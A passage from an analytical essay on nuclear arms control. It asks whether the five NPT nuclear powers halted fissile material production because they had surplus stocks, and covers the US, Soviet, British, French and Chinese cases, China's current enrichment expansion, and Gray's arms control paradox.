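| China | 1987 | 1987 or about 1991 | Never formally | Still growing | No declaration | HEU 14 ± 3; plutonium 2.9 ± 0.6 (2020) |

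Sources disagree on some dates because reprocessing can go on for years after the reactors close. The last American production reactors stopped in 1988, but a chronology on the Federation of American Scientists website dates the American halt to 1992, when reprocessing for weapons ended. France's military reprocessing plant ran until 1993, a year after the usual date for the French halt.

China's dates are less certain. In its plant-by-plant account, the panel says that one plutonium reactor closed in about 1984, the other closed by November 1986, and military reprocessing ended in 1987. Elsewhere in the same report, it says that China stopped at about the time it joined the NPT, in March 1992. Some accounts give 1991, which is closer to the later date. In 1995 Fetter and von Hippel found almost no public information about the Chinese plants, and they mentioned reports that one or both reactors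 were producing electricity. According to the panel's *Global Fissile Material Report 2013* (2013), China indicated informally that it had stopped.

States sometimes declared a halt decades after they had stopped production. The United States stopped making HEU for weapons in 1964, during the cutbacks under President Johnson, but only promised in 1992 not to resume. For those 28 years it was free to start again. Britain waited even longer, from 1962 to 1995.

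Britain could stop making HEU without having a surplus, because it could get more from the United States. In one set of exchanges, it traded 5.4 tonnes of plutonium for 7.5 tonnes of American HEU and a few kilograms of tritium. If a state has another supplier, the end of its own production doesn't show that it has enough.

### Why the American reactors closed

In the early 1980s the United States was trying to make more plutonium. The Reagan administration was building up nuclear forces, and in 1983 it reopened PUREX, a reprocessing plant at Hanford that had been idle since 1972. It also wanted to restart the L-Reactor, which had closed in 1968, at the Savannah River site in South Carolina. According to Burr, a safety lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council delayed the restart by two years.

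These restarts came while the total number of American warheads was falling. The government was replacing old warheads with fewer, more modern ones and still wanted new plutonium, so a shrinking arsenal was evidently not enough to end production. The administration did not resume making HEU for weapons, which suggests that it reopened plants only for the material it wanted more of.

The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 made these old plants much harder to defend. Energy Secretary John Herrington ordered safety studies of the American production reactors, including the N-Reactor at Hanford, which had a graphite core like Chernobyl's. His department closed the N-Reactor for modifications a few months later and then decided not to reopen it, as Physics Today reported in *DOE Wants New Weapons Reactors to Replace Aging, Troubled Ones* (1988). The three reactors still working at Savannah River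 were more than 30 years old, and the department had already limited them to 45 percent of full power because of safety concerns.

In August 1988 operators tried to restart one of them, the P-Reactor, after four months of maintenance. They could not sustain a chain reaction, partly because helium-3, a gas left by decaying tritium, was absorbing neutrons. They kept pulling out control rods instead of shutting down to find the cause, and the power surged briefly each time. The Energy Department concluded that the reactor had never been out of control but criticised the operators for neglecting basic checks. An official at Du Pont, the company running the site, said the same mistake at higher power might have caused a tragedy.

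All three reactors then stayed shut. In October the Los Angeles Times article *Nuclear Plant May Be Shut a Long Time* said that the site had suffered up to 30 significant mishaps over three decades, many never reported. The department had no timetable for restarting them. In November 1989 safety and environmental problems also stopped work at Rocky Flats, the plant near Denver that shaped plutonium into weapon parts.

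Safety therefore explains when production stopped. Burr says that plutonium production ended "mainly for environmental reasons". But only a few years earlier, the government had overcome a lawsuit to reopen the L-Reactor, and this time it did not reopen any reactor to make plutonium.

Herrington had given a likely reason six months before the P-Reactor incident. "We're awash in plutonium," he told a congressional subcommittee in February 1988. "We have more plutonium than we need." He had some motive to say this, since his department had shut the N-Reactor the year before and a plentiful stock made that loss easier to accept. But he said it before the final shutdown, so it wasn't an excuse invented afterwards. In 1989 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, agreed that existing plutonium was "obviously sufficient" for a deterrent of its current size.

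The size of that surplus is hard to calculate because it depends on how much plutonium the average warhead contained. American reactors made 90.6 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, of which about 82 tonnes remained after nuclear tests and other losses. In 1990 the United States had about 21,000 warheads. At 4 kg each, they would have contained 84 tonnes, leaving no surplus. At 3 kg each, they would have contained 63 tonnes, leaving a surplus of 19 tonnes. The 4 kg average can't show whether there was a surplus, because it is based on the assumption that the whole Cold War stock was in use.

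Even with no large store of plutonium, the United States could have managed without making more, as long as its arsenal did not grow. Factories had been recycling plutonium from retired warheads into new ones since the 1950s. If a state retires one warhead for each one it builds, and the designs need similar amounts of plutonium, it can modernise its arsenal indefinitely without a working reactor.

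### Tritium from the same reactors

The Savannah River reactors made both plutonium and tritium, so closing them cut off the supply of both. Safety, pollution, lawsuits and cost were much the same for both materials, but the Los Angeles Times reported that the government had enough plutonium and was short of tritium. Senior officials thought they might have to deactivate some warheads to recover material for more important ones.

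The government therefore planned differently for tritium and plutonium. On 3 August 1988, six days before the failed restart, Herrington proposed two new reactors, which his department expected to cost $6.8 billion. One would make all the tritium the armed forces then required, and the other would make half that amount. His main justification was that tritium decays. In March 1990 the department announced that it planned no further reactor production of plutonium "for the foreseeable future", but it still intended to keep the ability to make tritium well into the twenty-first century.

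The best evidence that a surplus mattered in the American case is that the government was willing to give up making plutonium but was prepared to spend billions of dollars to replace the reactors that made tritium, which was running out. If safety or pollution had been the whole explanation, it should have been as willing to give up tritium.

Tritium production had stopped even though the government had no surplus. An accident can force a state to stop making something it wants, at least for a time. The United States then got through the shortage partly by cutting its arsenal, since it could recycle the tritium from retired warheads. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. Tritium has a 12-year half-life, so halving the number of warheads postpones a shortage by about 12 years.

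The country's lower need for plutonium reduced production, but the closures also removed some of that need. After Rocky Flats shut, the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory began designing warheads that could reuse the plutonium cores of old ones without reshaping them, and tested the idea in 1991. This change came too late to explain Herrington's statement of February 1988, but it may have helped make the shutdown permanent.

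### Four years without a declaration

The United States did not declare a halt in 1989, which suggests that a surplus alone was not enough to produce one. Its plutonium reactors were closed, and its energy secretary had said that it had too much plutonium. Gorbachev endorsed a cutoff that January, but the new administration of President George H. W. Bush opposed his proposal, according to Fetter and von Hippel. Burr reports that the administration also opposed two measures that antinuclear groups supported, a moratorium on plutonium production and a bill, the International Plutonium Control Act.

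These refusals are easier to understand if the administration valued the ability to make plutonium more than the plutonium itself. Herrington had called the country awash in plutonium, yet later that year he wanted his new reactors to provide "a steady, reliable supply of tritium and plutonium". Similarly, the Joint Chiefs had resisted a binding cutoff in 1968 while the United States was closing reactors it no longer needed. Distrust of Gorbachev may also explain the refusals.

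Over the next three years the government found that it needed less and less plutonium. It set the requirement through the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Memorandum, a secret document that listed the warheads to be built and kept over the next fifteen years. The Energy and Defense Departments drafted it and the president signed it. In March 1990 the Energy Department still expected to need plutonium from scrap and factory residues as well as from retired warheads. Less than a year later it was planning for stockpiles 30 to 85 percent smaller than in 1990, and it concluded that retired warheads alone would supply enough plutonium for any of them.

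Bush announced larger cuts in September 1991 and January 1992. Together with a new treaty with Moscow, they would reduce the active arsenal from 19,420 warheads to 6,300 by 2000. He also cancelled further production of the only type of warhead still being made, leaving the United States with none in production for the first time since the Cold War began. *Rethinking Plutonium* estimated that the planned retirements could release more than 66 tonnes of plutonium. American reactors had averaged about two tonnes a year since 1944, so this was equivalent to about 32 years of production.

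On 13 July 1992 Bush announced that the United States would not produce plutonium or HEU for nuclear explosives, but he left out tritium. Observers at the time recognised that the United States was giving up little. Bellamy, in *Bush announces new nuclear cut-back*, reported the view that further production would have been "nonsensical" with so many warheads awaiting destruction. Gary Milhollin, who ran a group that monitored the spread of nuclear weapons, called the announcement "fairly insignificant".

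Bush's official reason for promising to halt production was to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The White House said the step was meant to encourage similar action in regions such as the Middle East and South Asia, in a fact sheet enclosed with *Letter dated 20 July 1992 from the Representative of the United States* (Ledogar, 1992). A surplus explains why Bush could make the promise without giving up much, but he also needed a reason to make it. He already had closed reactors and ample plutonium when he took office. By 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed, he had agreed on deep arms cuts with Russian President Boris Yeltsin, and he wanted other countries to accept restrictions.

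Eleven days before announcing the halt, Bush (1992), in *Statement on the United States Nuclear Weapons Initiative*, linked the cuts to politics, saying they had come in the wake of "momentous changes" in the former Soviet Union. On this account, political change lowered the requirement, which enlarged the surplus.

### The Soviet halt

Western governments dismissed Gorbachev's 1989 announcement for much the same reason that critics dismissed Bush's three years later. The State Department said Moscow would keep "substantial production capabilities". Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, made an early version of the surplus claim. She told Parliament that the halt would not affect Soviet weapons capability because the Soviet Union already had stockpiles of both materials, which do not decay significantly (Hansard 1989).

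The Soviet stock was very large. In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, said that the 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) Russia was offering for sale were about 40 percent of its reserves, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010*. Fetter and von Hippel wrote in 1995 that Russia no longer made weapon-grade HEU because it had a surplus.

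But these statements describe Russia after the Soviet collapse and the cuts of 1991 and 1992, so they explain why Russia did not resume production better than why Gorbachev stopped it. In 1989 the Soviet arsenal was only three years past its peak of about 45,000 warheads, and no Soviet planning document comparable to the American statements shows what his government thought it needed. The Soviet Union may already have had more HEU than it wanted, or Gorbachev may have decided that it needed far fewer weapons and stopped production as part of that change.

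Gorbachev's diplomacy makes the second possibility plausible. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2008) show that he was ready for rapid progress on arms control in December 1988, when President-elect Bush asked for time to review the issues. The uranium announcement was one of a series of unilateral gestures, and Gorbachev did not ask the West to match it. He called it a step towards ending all production of fissile material for weapons. A large stock would have made the gesture safe, but earlier Soviet leaders also had large stocks and did not make it.

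Russia's case shows that a state may keep producing plutonium even when it has a surplus. By 1995 Russia had shut ten of its 13 plutonium reactors. *Managing Military Uranium and Plutonium in the United States* (Bunn and Holdren, 1997) reported that hundreds of thousands of people in nearby cities depended on the other three for heat and power. The spent fuel was hard to store, so Russia continued to reprocess it, separating one to two tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium a year that it did not want for weapons. In 1994 Russia signed an agreement with the United States to close the reactors by 2000, but never let it take effect because it was not confident of finding another source of energy.

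American reactors stopped making tritium while the government still wanted it, and Russian reactors kept making plutonium after the government had no military use for it. Whether a plant runs depends on its condition and its other uses as well as on the demand for weapons, so a government's promise not to use new material in weapons is better evidence of what it thinks it needs.

### Britain, France and China

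We lack planning documents that directly show how much material the three smaller powers required. We can still roughly test whether their stocks were surplus by assuming they needed 6 kg of plutonium per warhead, with 4 kg for the warhead itself and 2 kg in reserve.

| State | Warheads used for the test | Plutonium needed at 6 kg each (tonnes) | Plutonium available (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 500 (peak) | 3.0 | 3.2, after declaring 4.4 excess |
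| France | 540 (peak) | 3.2 | 4.9 ± 1 |
| China | 360 (2020) | 2.2 | 2.9 ± 0.6 |

All three states probably had enough plutonium for their largest arsenal during the halt or, in China's case, for its arsenal more than thirty years after its reactors closed. The margins are thin for Britain and China, and a government that wanted a larger reserve would have been short. But by this test, none of the three clearly stopped while it still needed plutonium for its own warheads.

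A state can stop production even when its arsenal isn't shrinking. France ended plutonium production in 1992, when its arsenal was at its largest, and China's arsenal grew slowly in the decades after its production ended. The original claim combines two conditions, shrinking arsenals and sufficient stocks, and these cases support only the second.

France kept making HEU for four years after it stopped making plutonium. The panel assumes about 12 kg of HEU per French warhead, so 540 warheads and the same reserve would need 9.7 tonnes. If the panel's revised estimate of about 10 tonnes is right, France had barely enough HEU when it stopped and was probably short in 1992. That would explain why it stopped making the two materials at different times. The explanation fails if the older estimate of 25 tonnes is right, because France would then have had far more HEU than it needed.

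Because France had refused to join a moratorium, Fetter and von Hippel suspected in 1995 that some of its HEU was for new weapons, though they noted it might also be fuel for submarines or tritium reactors. France had other reasons to stop by 1996. It had moved its newer submarines to low-enriched fuel, apparently to avoid building another HEU plant when the old one at Pierrelatte wore out. It also ended nuclear testing in January 1996, a month before it declared the halt.

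Britain seems to have timed its halt for diplomatic reasons. It declared the halt in April 1995, shortly before the NPT's members voted on whether to extend the treaty indefinitely. The United States had tried to arrange a joint announcement by all five nuclear powers before the vote, but France and China declined. According to a summary of Bush's letter to Prime Minister John Major on 13 July 1992, in *Pages 76-78 from DEFE 70-2838* (2023), Major had earlier raised a concern about the American commitment, and officials had found wording that would not create problems for Britain. The summary does not explain the concern, but Britain may not yet have been ready to make the same promise.

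China had enough plutonium for its own plans, but not for parity with the United States or Russia. Its stock was less than a twenty-fifth of the American one and an even smaller fraction of the Russian one, so a government that wanted parity would have kept its reactors running for decades. China had a small arsenal and a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. From the early 1980s it was also converting much of its nuclear industry to civilian work, so economic priorities may have mattered as much as any calculation about warheads.

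After China stopped producing fissile material, it was still unwilling to commit to the halt. Fetter and von Hippel thought it was reluctant to sign a treaty that would make its inferiority permanent, especially while the United States was trying to loosen limits on missile defence. Bunn and Holdren reported that China had made no promise to refrain from future production unless there was a negotiated agreement. China had enough material for its current plan but wanted to be able to change it. It has since expanded its arsenal.

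### Was the surplus a cause or a result?

A surplus was not enough to bring about a declared halt. The United States had more plutonium than it needed by February 1988, but its government opposed a moratorium for the next few years. Cost and surplus are not completely separate explanations, because a government has reason to stop when production costs more than the material is worth to it. After Chernobyl, safe production became more expensive, and the surplus made each additional kilogram less valuable. The Reagan administration had accepted lawsuits and delays when it wanted more plutonium, but its successors wanted plutonium less and faced higher production costs.

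It is harder to say whether a surplus was necessary. None of the five clearly made a lasting promise to stop while its own plans called for more material. France's decision to stop making HEU comes closest to an exception, but the estimates are too uncertain to settle it. The Soviet decision of 1989 could be another, but nobody can tell without knowing how much material Soviet planners thought they needed.

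Another problem is that deep cuts in an arsenal almost automatically create a surplus. In the invented example above, halving the planned arsenal turned a shortage of 20 tonnes into a surplus of 40.

The American cuts announced in 1991 and 1992 went further, removing about two-thirds of the active arsenal. Even if the United States had been badly short of plutonium two years earlier, it would have had a surplus by the time it declared its halt. The surplus of 1992 is therefore weak evidence about whether the United States could have halted without one. Most of that surplus came from the decision to keep fewer weapons, which was itself a considerable act of restraint between rivals.

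Politics explains only part of this. Herrington described a surplus in February 1988, before the Berlin Wall fell and the largest cuts were made. That surplus came from four decades of production and an arsenal that had stopped growing. It allowed the government to leave the plutonium reactors closed, and when the Cold War ended, the much larger surplus allowed Bush to promise not to reopen them. Without the earlier surplus, the United States might well have built new plutonium reactors in the 1990s, and then had to decide whether to close working plants when the requirement fell.

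Surplus stocks were one reason for the halts as a whole, but not the only one. A state with a sufficient stock gave up little by stopping, and no government is known to have promised to stop without one. But accidents determined when American production ended, and diplomacy helped determine when four of the states made their promises. The end of the Cold War then made the surpluses of the two largest powers much bigger.

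### What five cases can show

The United States between 1988 and 1992 shows that a surplus does not by itself lead to a halt. To test whether a surplus is necessary, we would need cases of states that lacked one, and the five provide almost none. They all seem to have had enough plutonium when they stopped making it for weapons, so we cannot tell from comparing them whether they would have stopped if they had not had enough.

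The five decisions were also connected, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence for or against the surplus claim. Most came within a few years of one another, during the same change in world politics, and Washington was lobbying the other governments to announce that they had stopped.

Comparing plutonium and tritium within the United States is more informative, because the government, the reactors and the accident were the same for both. The comparison supports the view that need affects what a state will give up. But it covers only one state, at a time when its main rival was weakening, and giving up tritium was a bigger concession than giving up plutonium. Before 1996, none of the five states had to decide whether to keep a declared halt after its needs had grown larger than its stock.

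## Do the halts hold when stocks stop being surplus?

Several nuclear powers want more warheads again. China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, Britain has raised the limit on the size of its arsenal, and President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal in March 2026. The United States is spending tens of billions of dollars on factories for warhead parts. If the five oldest nuclear powers stopped making fissile material only because they lost little by stopping, their halts should weaken once they start to lose something by it.

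A growing arsenal doesn't by itself make a halt hard to keep, because a state with a large enough stock can build warheads for decades without making more material. If the claim is right, governments will restart production only when they need more material than they have. Among the five, only China seems close to needing more, and it is also the only one that never declared a halt.

### Why China wants more than it used to

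China's old stock of fissile material is about as large as it was when production ended, so any shortage has to come from a change in what its leaders want. In *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026), Hui Zhang, a Chinese nuclear physicist at Harvard, draws on Chinese-language sources to argue that the size of China's nuclear force has always depended on whom its leaders see as the main adversary. They built the force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union, judged it sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and then stopped producing fissile material. That force could do almost nothing to the United States, which was then close to being an ally.

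After 2011, China's leaders began to treat the United States as the chief threat. Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16 set the size of a new force. Its planners worried most that American weapons could destroy Chinese missiles before launch and that missile defences could stop any that survived. Since 2020 China has built about 320 silos for long-range missiles, and the US Defense Department expects it to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030.

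On this account, China acted as the surplus claim predicts, stopping when it had enough for its plan, which then grew decades later. The Chinese government maintains that nothing fundamental has changed, and in its November 2025 white paper it still describes its forces as "at the minimum level required for national security". That minimum has no fixed size because it depends on how many missiles would survive an American attack.

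### Six tonnes or sixty-six

A second work by the same author, Zhang (2026), in *China’s Uranium Enrichment Expansion*, compares the old stock with the new plan. China's 14 tonnes of HEU would be enough for about 700 modern warheads, or 20 kg each. Its 2.9 tonnes of plutonium would be enough for about 830, or 3.5 kg each. HEU therefore runs out first. For 1,000 warheads, China would need

1,000 × 20 kg = 20 tonnes of HEU, which is 6 tonnes more than it has.

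Plutonium would fall short too, by about 0.6 tonnes, but the estimate of the plutonium stock could be wrong by that much.

These figures include no reserve. Zhang points out that the other nuclear powers hold enough material for 3.5 to 4.6 times their current arsenals. At a similar ratio, China would need about 80 tonnes of HEU and would have to make 66 tonnes of that. The table adds a middle case with the same reserve as the earlier invented example, half as much again as the warheads contain. The last column compares each amount with the 120 tonnes that Zhang estimates China's enrichment plant at Emeishan could have made by 2025 if it had made nothing else.

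| Reserve for 1,000 warheads | HEU required (tonnes) | New HEU needed (tonnes) | Share of Emeishan's possible output to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 6 | 5% |
| Half as much again | 30 | 16 | 13% |
| Four times the arsenal's content | 80 | 66 | 55% |

The 66-tonne case is the least convincing. The United States and Russia hold several times what their warheads contain because they retired most of their Cold War arsenals and kept much of the material. Their ratios are therefore weak evidence of how large a reserve a planner would choose to produce. Before 2016, China's plutonium stock was 3.5 to 4 times what its arsenal contained, but that was also because the stock was old and the arsenal had stayed small.

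Even the 6-tonne figure depends on assuming 20 kg per warhead. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) gives a range of 4 to 25 kg for different designs. If China's new warheads averaged 14 kg, it could build 1,000 of them from its old HEU. The HEU stock is also uncertain by 3 tonnes either way.

China has probably not yet run out of the HEU it made before its halt. Its roughly 620 warheads contain 12.4 tonnes at 20 kg each, so it could have built all of them from that stock. In its latest assessment, the US Defense Department noted "a slower rate of production compared to previous years" and put the warhead stockpile in the low 600s through 2024. China may have slowed down to stretch its last tonne or two of HEU, or because its missiles weren't ready.

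### The plants at Emeishan

Whether China has restarted production depends on how it is using its enrichment plants. Analysts measure the plants' work in separative work units (SWU). It takes roughly 200 SWU to make a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium, and about 130,000 SWU a year to fuel a large power reactor. Zhang estimates that China's commercial capacity will reach 15.4 million SWU a year by the end of 2026, up from 7.4 million in 2020. About 5.8 million of this is at Lanzhou, 4.2 million at Hanzhong and 5.4 million at Emeishan.

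Zhang suspects Emeishan for two reasons. First, it is outside civilian oversight, whereas China has offered the Lanzhou and Hanzhong plants for international safeguards and its civilian nuclear regulator reports on them every year. Second, the civilian programme appears not to need it. Between 2010 and 2025 China's plants produced about 92 million SWU and the country imported another 54 million. Its reactors required about 89 million and it exported 17 million, leaving a surplus of about 41 million.

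The timing also suggests a link to the nuclear build-up. *Rapid expansion of China's enrichment capacity at Emeishan* (Zhang, 2026) reports that builders began a third large plant at the site in early 2015, suspended work, and resumed in late 2020, as the build-up was gathering pace. The plant began operating in 2023. Satellite images show that builders started a fourth plant in late 2024 and finished it in April 2026. It could begin operating by the end of 2026, which would bring Emeishan to about 2.5 times its capacity before 2023.

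Zhang calls this evidence circumstantial, because the same plants serve a fast-growing civilian programme. None of it shows that China has made any new HEU for weapons. China was not on the International Panel on Fissile Materials' June 2026 list of states still producing military material.

In its introduction to *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion*, which it published in October, the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC) acknowledges that most experts think the expansion is for nuclear power. China has 64 power reactors, is building 38 more, and plans to have 110 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2030. Weeks before that paper came out, Zhang (2026) calculated in *China to operate two more large enrichment plants* that a total of 14.4 million SWU a year would be about right for reactors on that scale. By 2035 China's reactors may need 22 million, far more than all three sites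 can now supply.

The surplus of 41 million SWU is also weaker evidence than it appears, because it came from imports. Over sixteen years, China's own plants produced only about 4 million SWU more than its reactors required, and China exported more than that. A government that wanted to stop depending on foreign fuel would have to expand enrichment. Zhang argues that Lanzhou, Hanzhong and imports could meet civilian needs until 2035 without Emeishan. But the two sites will have a combined capacity of about 10 million SWU a year at the end of 2026, so Zhang must be assuming new plants, continued imports or both.

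Civilian demand could explain the timing, too. China suspended several enrichment projects between 2016 and 2019, largely because it was building reactors more slowly, and resumed them around 2020. Other countries are also expanding enrichment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (2026) reports that the US Energy Department awarded $2.7 billion in January 2026 for new enrichment capacity.

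In any case, the expansion is poor evidence of a small restart. Making 6 tonnes of HEU takes about 1.2 million SWU. The Emeishan plants that existed before 2023 could have supplied that in roughly six months, so China didn't have to double its capacity to reach 1,000 warheads. If it expanded for military reasons, it probably wanted a large reserve or an arsenal well beyond 1,000.

American officials have paid more attention to plutonium. China has built two CFR-600 breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume, at Xiapu on its south-east coast. The second probably began trial operation in autumn 2026 (Zhang 2026, *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor*). The Defense Department has said that such reactors will supply the extra plutonium for China's new warheads (Rust, *Is Russia Helping China Expand Its Nuclear Weapons Program*). But Russia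 supplies the fuel and some of the technology on terms that rule out military use of the plutonium. China could switch to its own fuel later. It has published no figures for its civilian plutonium since 2016, so outsiders can't easily check how it uses the plutonium.

If China did restart, it would break no formal promise. According to the Pakistani research centre CISS (2026), an American delegate told the Conference on Disarmament in 2026 that China was the only one of the five without a moratorium. Restarting would, however, go against China's long-standing support for a cutoff treaty.

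### Rearming from storage

The four states that declared halts have no such shortage. France is the clearest case because it has said where the material for its new warheads will come from. *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Macron ordered more warheads on 2 March 2026 and said France would stop publishing the size of its arsenal. Soon afterwards Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, told a newspaper that France had kept the uranium and plutonium from warheads dismantled after the Cold War. She called this stock "fully sufficient" for the new warheads, as translated in IPFM's *France can use its existing stock of fissile materials* (2026).

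IPFM estimates that 300 French warheads contain about 1.2 of the 6 tonnes of plutonium available for weapons, and about 5 of the 25 tonnes of HEU. At that rate, France could have about 1,500 warheads without making new material. The HEU estimate may be much too high, though. If France has only the 6 to 10 tonnes that a 2014 analysis of its enrichment plant suggested, it has enough HEU for only 360 to 600 warheads. This might be why the Atlantic Council's *What Macron's changes to French nuclear policy mean for European security* concludes that the 1996 halt limits any large-scale expansion, though France can add some warheads.

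France does need new tritium, because tritium decays and, according to Vautrin, could not be recycled. In 2024 it announced a programme to produce tritium in a civilian power reactor at Civaux. The United States made the same distinction between tritium and fissile material in 1988. Britain also has a comfortable margin, since 260 warheads at 4 kg each would use about one tonne of its 3.2 tonnes of military plutonium.

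Russia's withdrawal from its plutonium agreement with the United States in October 2025 did not return any plutonium to weapons. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) notes that the agreement had never entered into force, because Moscow never officially published the law ratifying it. When President Putin suspended Russian participation in 2016, he also decreed that Russia would not use the 34 tonnes it had agreed to eliminate for any military purpose, and the withdrawal law does not revoke that decree. Russia has about five times as much other military plutonium as its stockpiled warheads contain, so it gives up almost nothing by keeping this promise.

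The United States has also stopped disposing of its surplus plutonium. It had been diluting the material and burying it in New Mexico until President Trump ordered a halt in May 2025, with an exception for legal obligations to South Carolina, where much of the plutonium is stored. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Seeks to Transform Surplus Plutonium into Nuclear Fuel* (2026) says five companies are negotiating for nearly 20 tonnes to use in reactors. That use would still be civilian, but the plutonium would stay in circulation instead of being buried.

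The plan has made American plutonium seem less plentiful. CSIS's *Pitting Nuclear Modernization Against Powering AI*, by the nuclear policy specialist Heather Williams, cites press reports that officials were struggling to find enough excess plutonium and were unhappy with how much the weapons programme was keeping. Senator Ed Markey, a long-standing critic of new nuclear weapons, objected that the plan would give away plutonium that could help maintain the arsenal. In 1988, by contrast, the energy secretary wanted Congress to know that the country had too much. Extra plutonium is evidently worth more to the United States now than it was then, even though the country is nowhere near needing to make more for weapons.

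The United States lacks the ability to turn plutonium into warheads. It has made very few pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, since Rocky Flats stopped work in 1989. Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, counts 31 between 2007 and 2011. In 2019 Congress required the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds American warheads, to become able to make 80 a year. The agency plans to make 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River, where the old production reactors stand. The baseline cost of that plant's main building alone is $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026).

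Critics say that the existing arsenal doesn't need the new pits. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, concluded in 2006 that most pits would last at least 100 years, and those in the stockpile are now 37 to 48 years old. It later found that the plutonium in existing pits is ageing slowly and that this doesn't cast doubt on their current performance, although it still recommended restoring some capacity to make more. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, argue that these findings don't support a requirement for 80 pits a year, "much less 205". They also argue that the country needs new warheads for its land-based missiles only if it wants to put more warheads on each missile.

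Whichever side is right, the United States has enough plutonium. At 4 kg each, 205 pits a year would use about 0.8 tonnes. The 38.4 tonnes in or available for American weapons would last more than 45 years at that rate, and the plutonium from each replaced pit returns to the stock. The government can therefore leave its plutonium production reactors shut while it rebuilds the pit factories at great expense.

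American enrichment plans do include new HEU. In 2025 the NNSA gave BWXT a contract worth up to $1.5 billion for a pilot centrifuge plant in Tennessee. The programme is meant to supply low-enriched uranium for making tritium and HEU for naval reactors, according to IPFM's *BWXT receives contract to build a pilot enrichment facility* (2025). According to American Nuclear Society's *BWXT’s Centrifuge Manufacturing Development Facility opens in Oak Ridge*, uranium used even indirectly for weapons must be free of peaceful-use restrictions, so the government can't simply buy it on the commercial market.

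Neither use violates the 1992 declaration, which covered only plutonium and HEU for nuclear explosives. But once the plant begins making HEU, which is expected around 2035, the United States will again have working machines that could make it for warheads. A future government that wanted to end the halt would have to build much less.

### The states that never stopped

The four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT have not declared a halt. The table compares their fissile material production with their stated positions on a cutoff. It draws mainly on the International Panel on Fissile Materials and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023).

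| State | Military production | Position on a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| India | Plutonium for weapons, HEU for naval reactors | Supports negotiations |
| Pakistan | Plutonium and HEU for weapons | Blocks negotiations unless a treaty also covers existing stocks |
| Israel | Plutonium, on outside estimates | Opposes it, doubting that it would prevent an Iranian bomb |
| North Korea | Able to make both materials | Accepted talks in principle in 2009, then announced more plutonium production |

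Pakistan's main argument against a cutoff is that it would lock in Pakistan's inferiority to India. Moscow similarly complained in 1964 that a cutoff would preserve the American lead. In 2025 Pakistan told the United Nations that the stocks a cutoff would not cover "can produce thousands of new nuclear weapons".

Pakistan's objection is sound, whatever its own interest in making it, and France's 2026 decision supports it. France has supported a cutoff and kept its own halt for thirty years, but it is now enlarging its arsenal from stored material, which the proposed treaty would not prevent.

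In February 2026, India (2026) repeated at the Conference on Disarmament that it supports negotiating a treaty. While Pakistan blocks the talks, India can support a treaty without having to stop producing fissile material, so its support is weak evidence of whether it would stop.

### How well surplus predicts who produces

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states roughly fit the surplus claim. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have more plutonium than their arsenals use and have not resumed making it for weapons. Pakistan, India and North Korea have small stocks and keep adding to them. Pakistan's complaints about India are evidence, apart from its continued production, that it wants more. The evidence that India wants more is thinner, and inferring it from India's continued production would be circular, because that assumes states produce only when they need more.

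Israel doesn't fit well with the idea that states stop production once they have a surplus. Its estimated 0.86 tonnes of plutonium would supply about 215 warheads, more than twice the 90 or so that analysts usually credit it with, yet analysts believe it still makes plutonium. It may be running its only production reactor mainly for tritium, in which case the plutonium is a by-product, as it was in Russia after 1994. It may also want a larger reserve than outsiders assume.

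NPT membership, which separates the five from the other four, predicts current production at least as well as surplus does, and its prediction is correct even for Israel. Perhaps the five have not resumed production because they accept a norm against it, or because resuming would embarrass them in front of the treaty's other members.

The two explanations differ over what a member would do if it ran short of fissile material. None of the four states that declared halts has run short, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. They have kept their halts even though demand has returned, but so far the halts have not stopped them from building any warhead they are known to want. France could become a test if its HEU stock is at the low end of the estimates and Macron's successors want several hundred more warheads.

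China is likely to be the first to run out of surplus. If it then makes new HEU for weapons, surplus will look like the better explanation for the halts, because NPT membership and decades of support for a cutoff will not have stopped it. If it instead limits its arsenal to what its old stock allows, it will be the first of the five known to have accepted a shortage. Outsiders may struggle to tell which has happened, because Emeishan has no international inspectors and, at its expected capacity, could make up the 6-tonne shortfall in under three months.

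## Do states give up only the weapons they no longer want more of?

The declared halts in fissile production have not yet hurt the states that made them. Other cases give some evidence of what states do when stopping hurts, because governments have at times stopped testing bombs, building missile defences or making nuclear material while they still wanted to continue. Political scientists have also long argued over a broader version of the surplus claim, that states limit only what they can easily do without.

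### Gray's paradox

Colin Gray, a strategist whose work influenced American defence policy from the 1970s, made the bleakest version of this argument. In *House of Cards* (1992), he concluded that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant" (quoted in Payne 2020, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm Control*). In his view, states want to limit each other's weapons because they are hostile, but the same hostility stops them from accepting limits that matter. Once they are on good terms, they would cut their forces anyway, so a treaty adds little. Gray called this the arms control paradox and thought nearly all twentieth-century experience confirmed it.

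Gray argues that the number of weapons a state wants depends on politics, and that a surplus appears after relations improve. The American cuts of 1991 and 1992 fit this well. But "unimportant" can be defined as loosely as "enough", so a fair test has to look at what each side thought it was giving up at the time.

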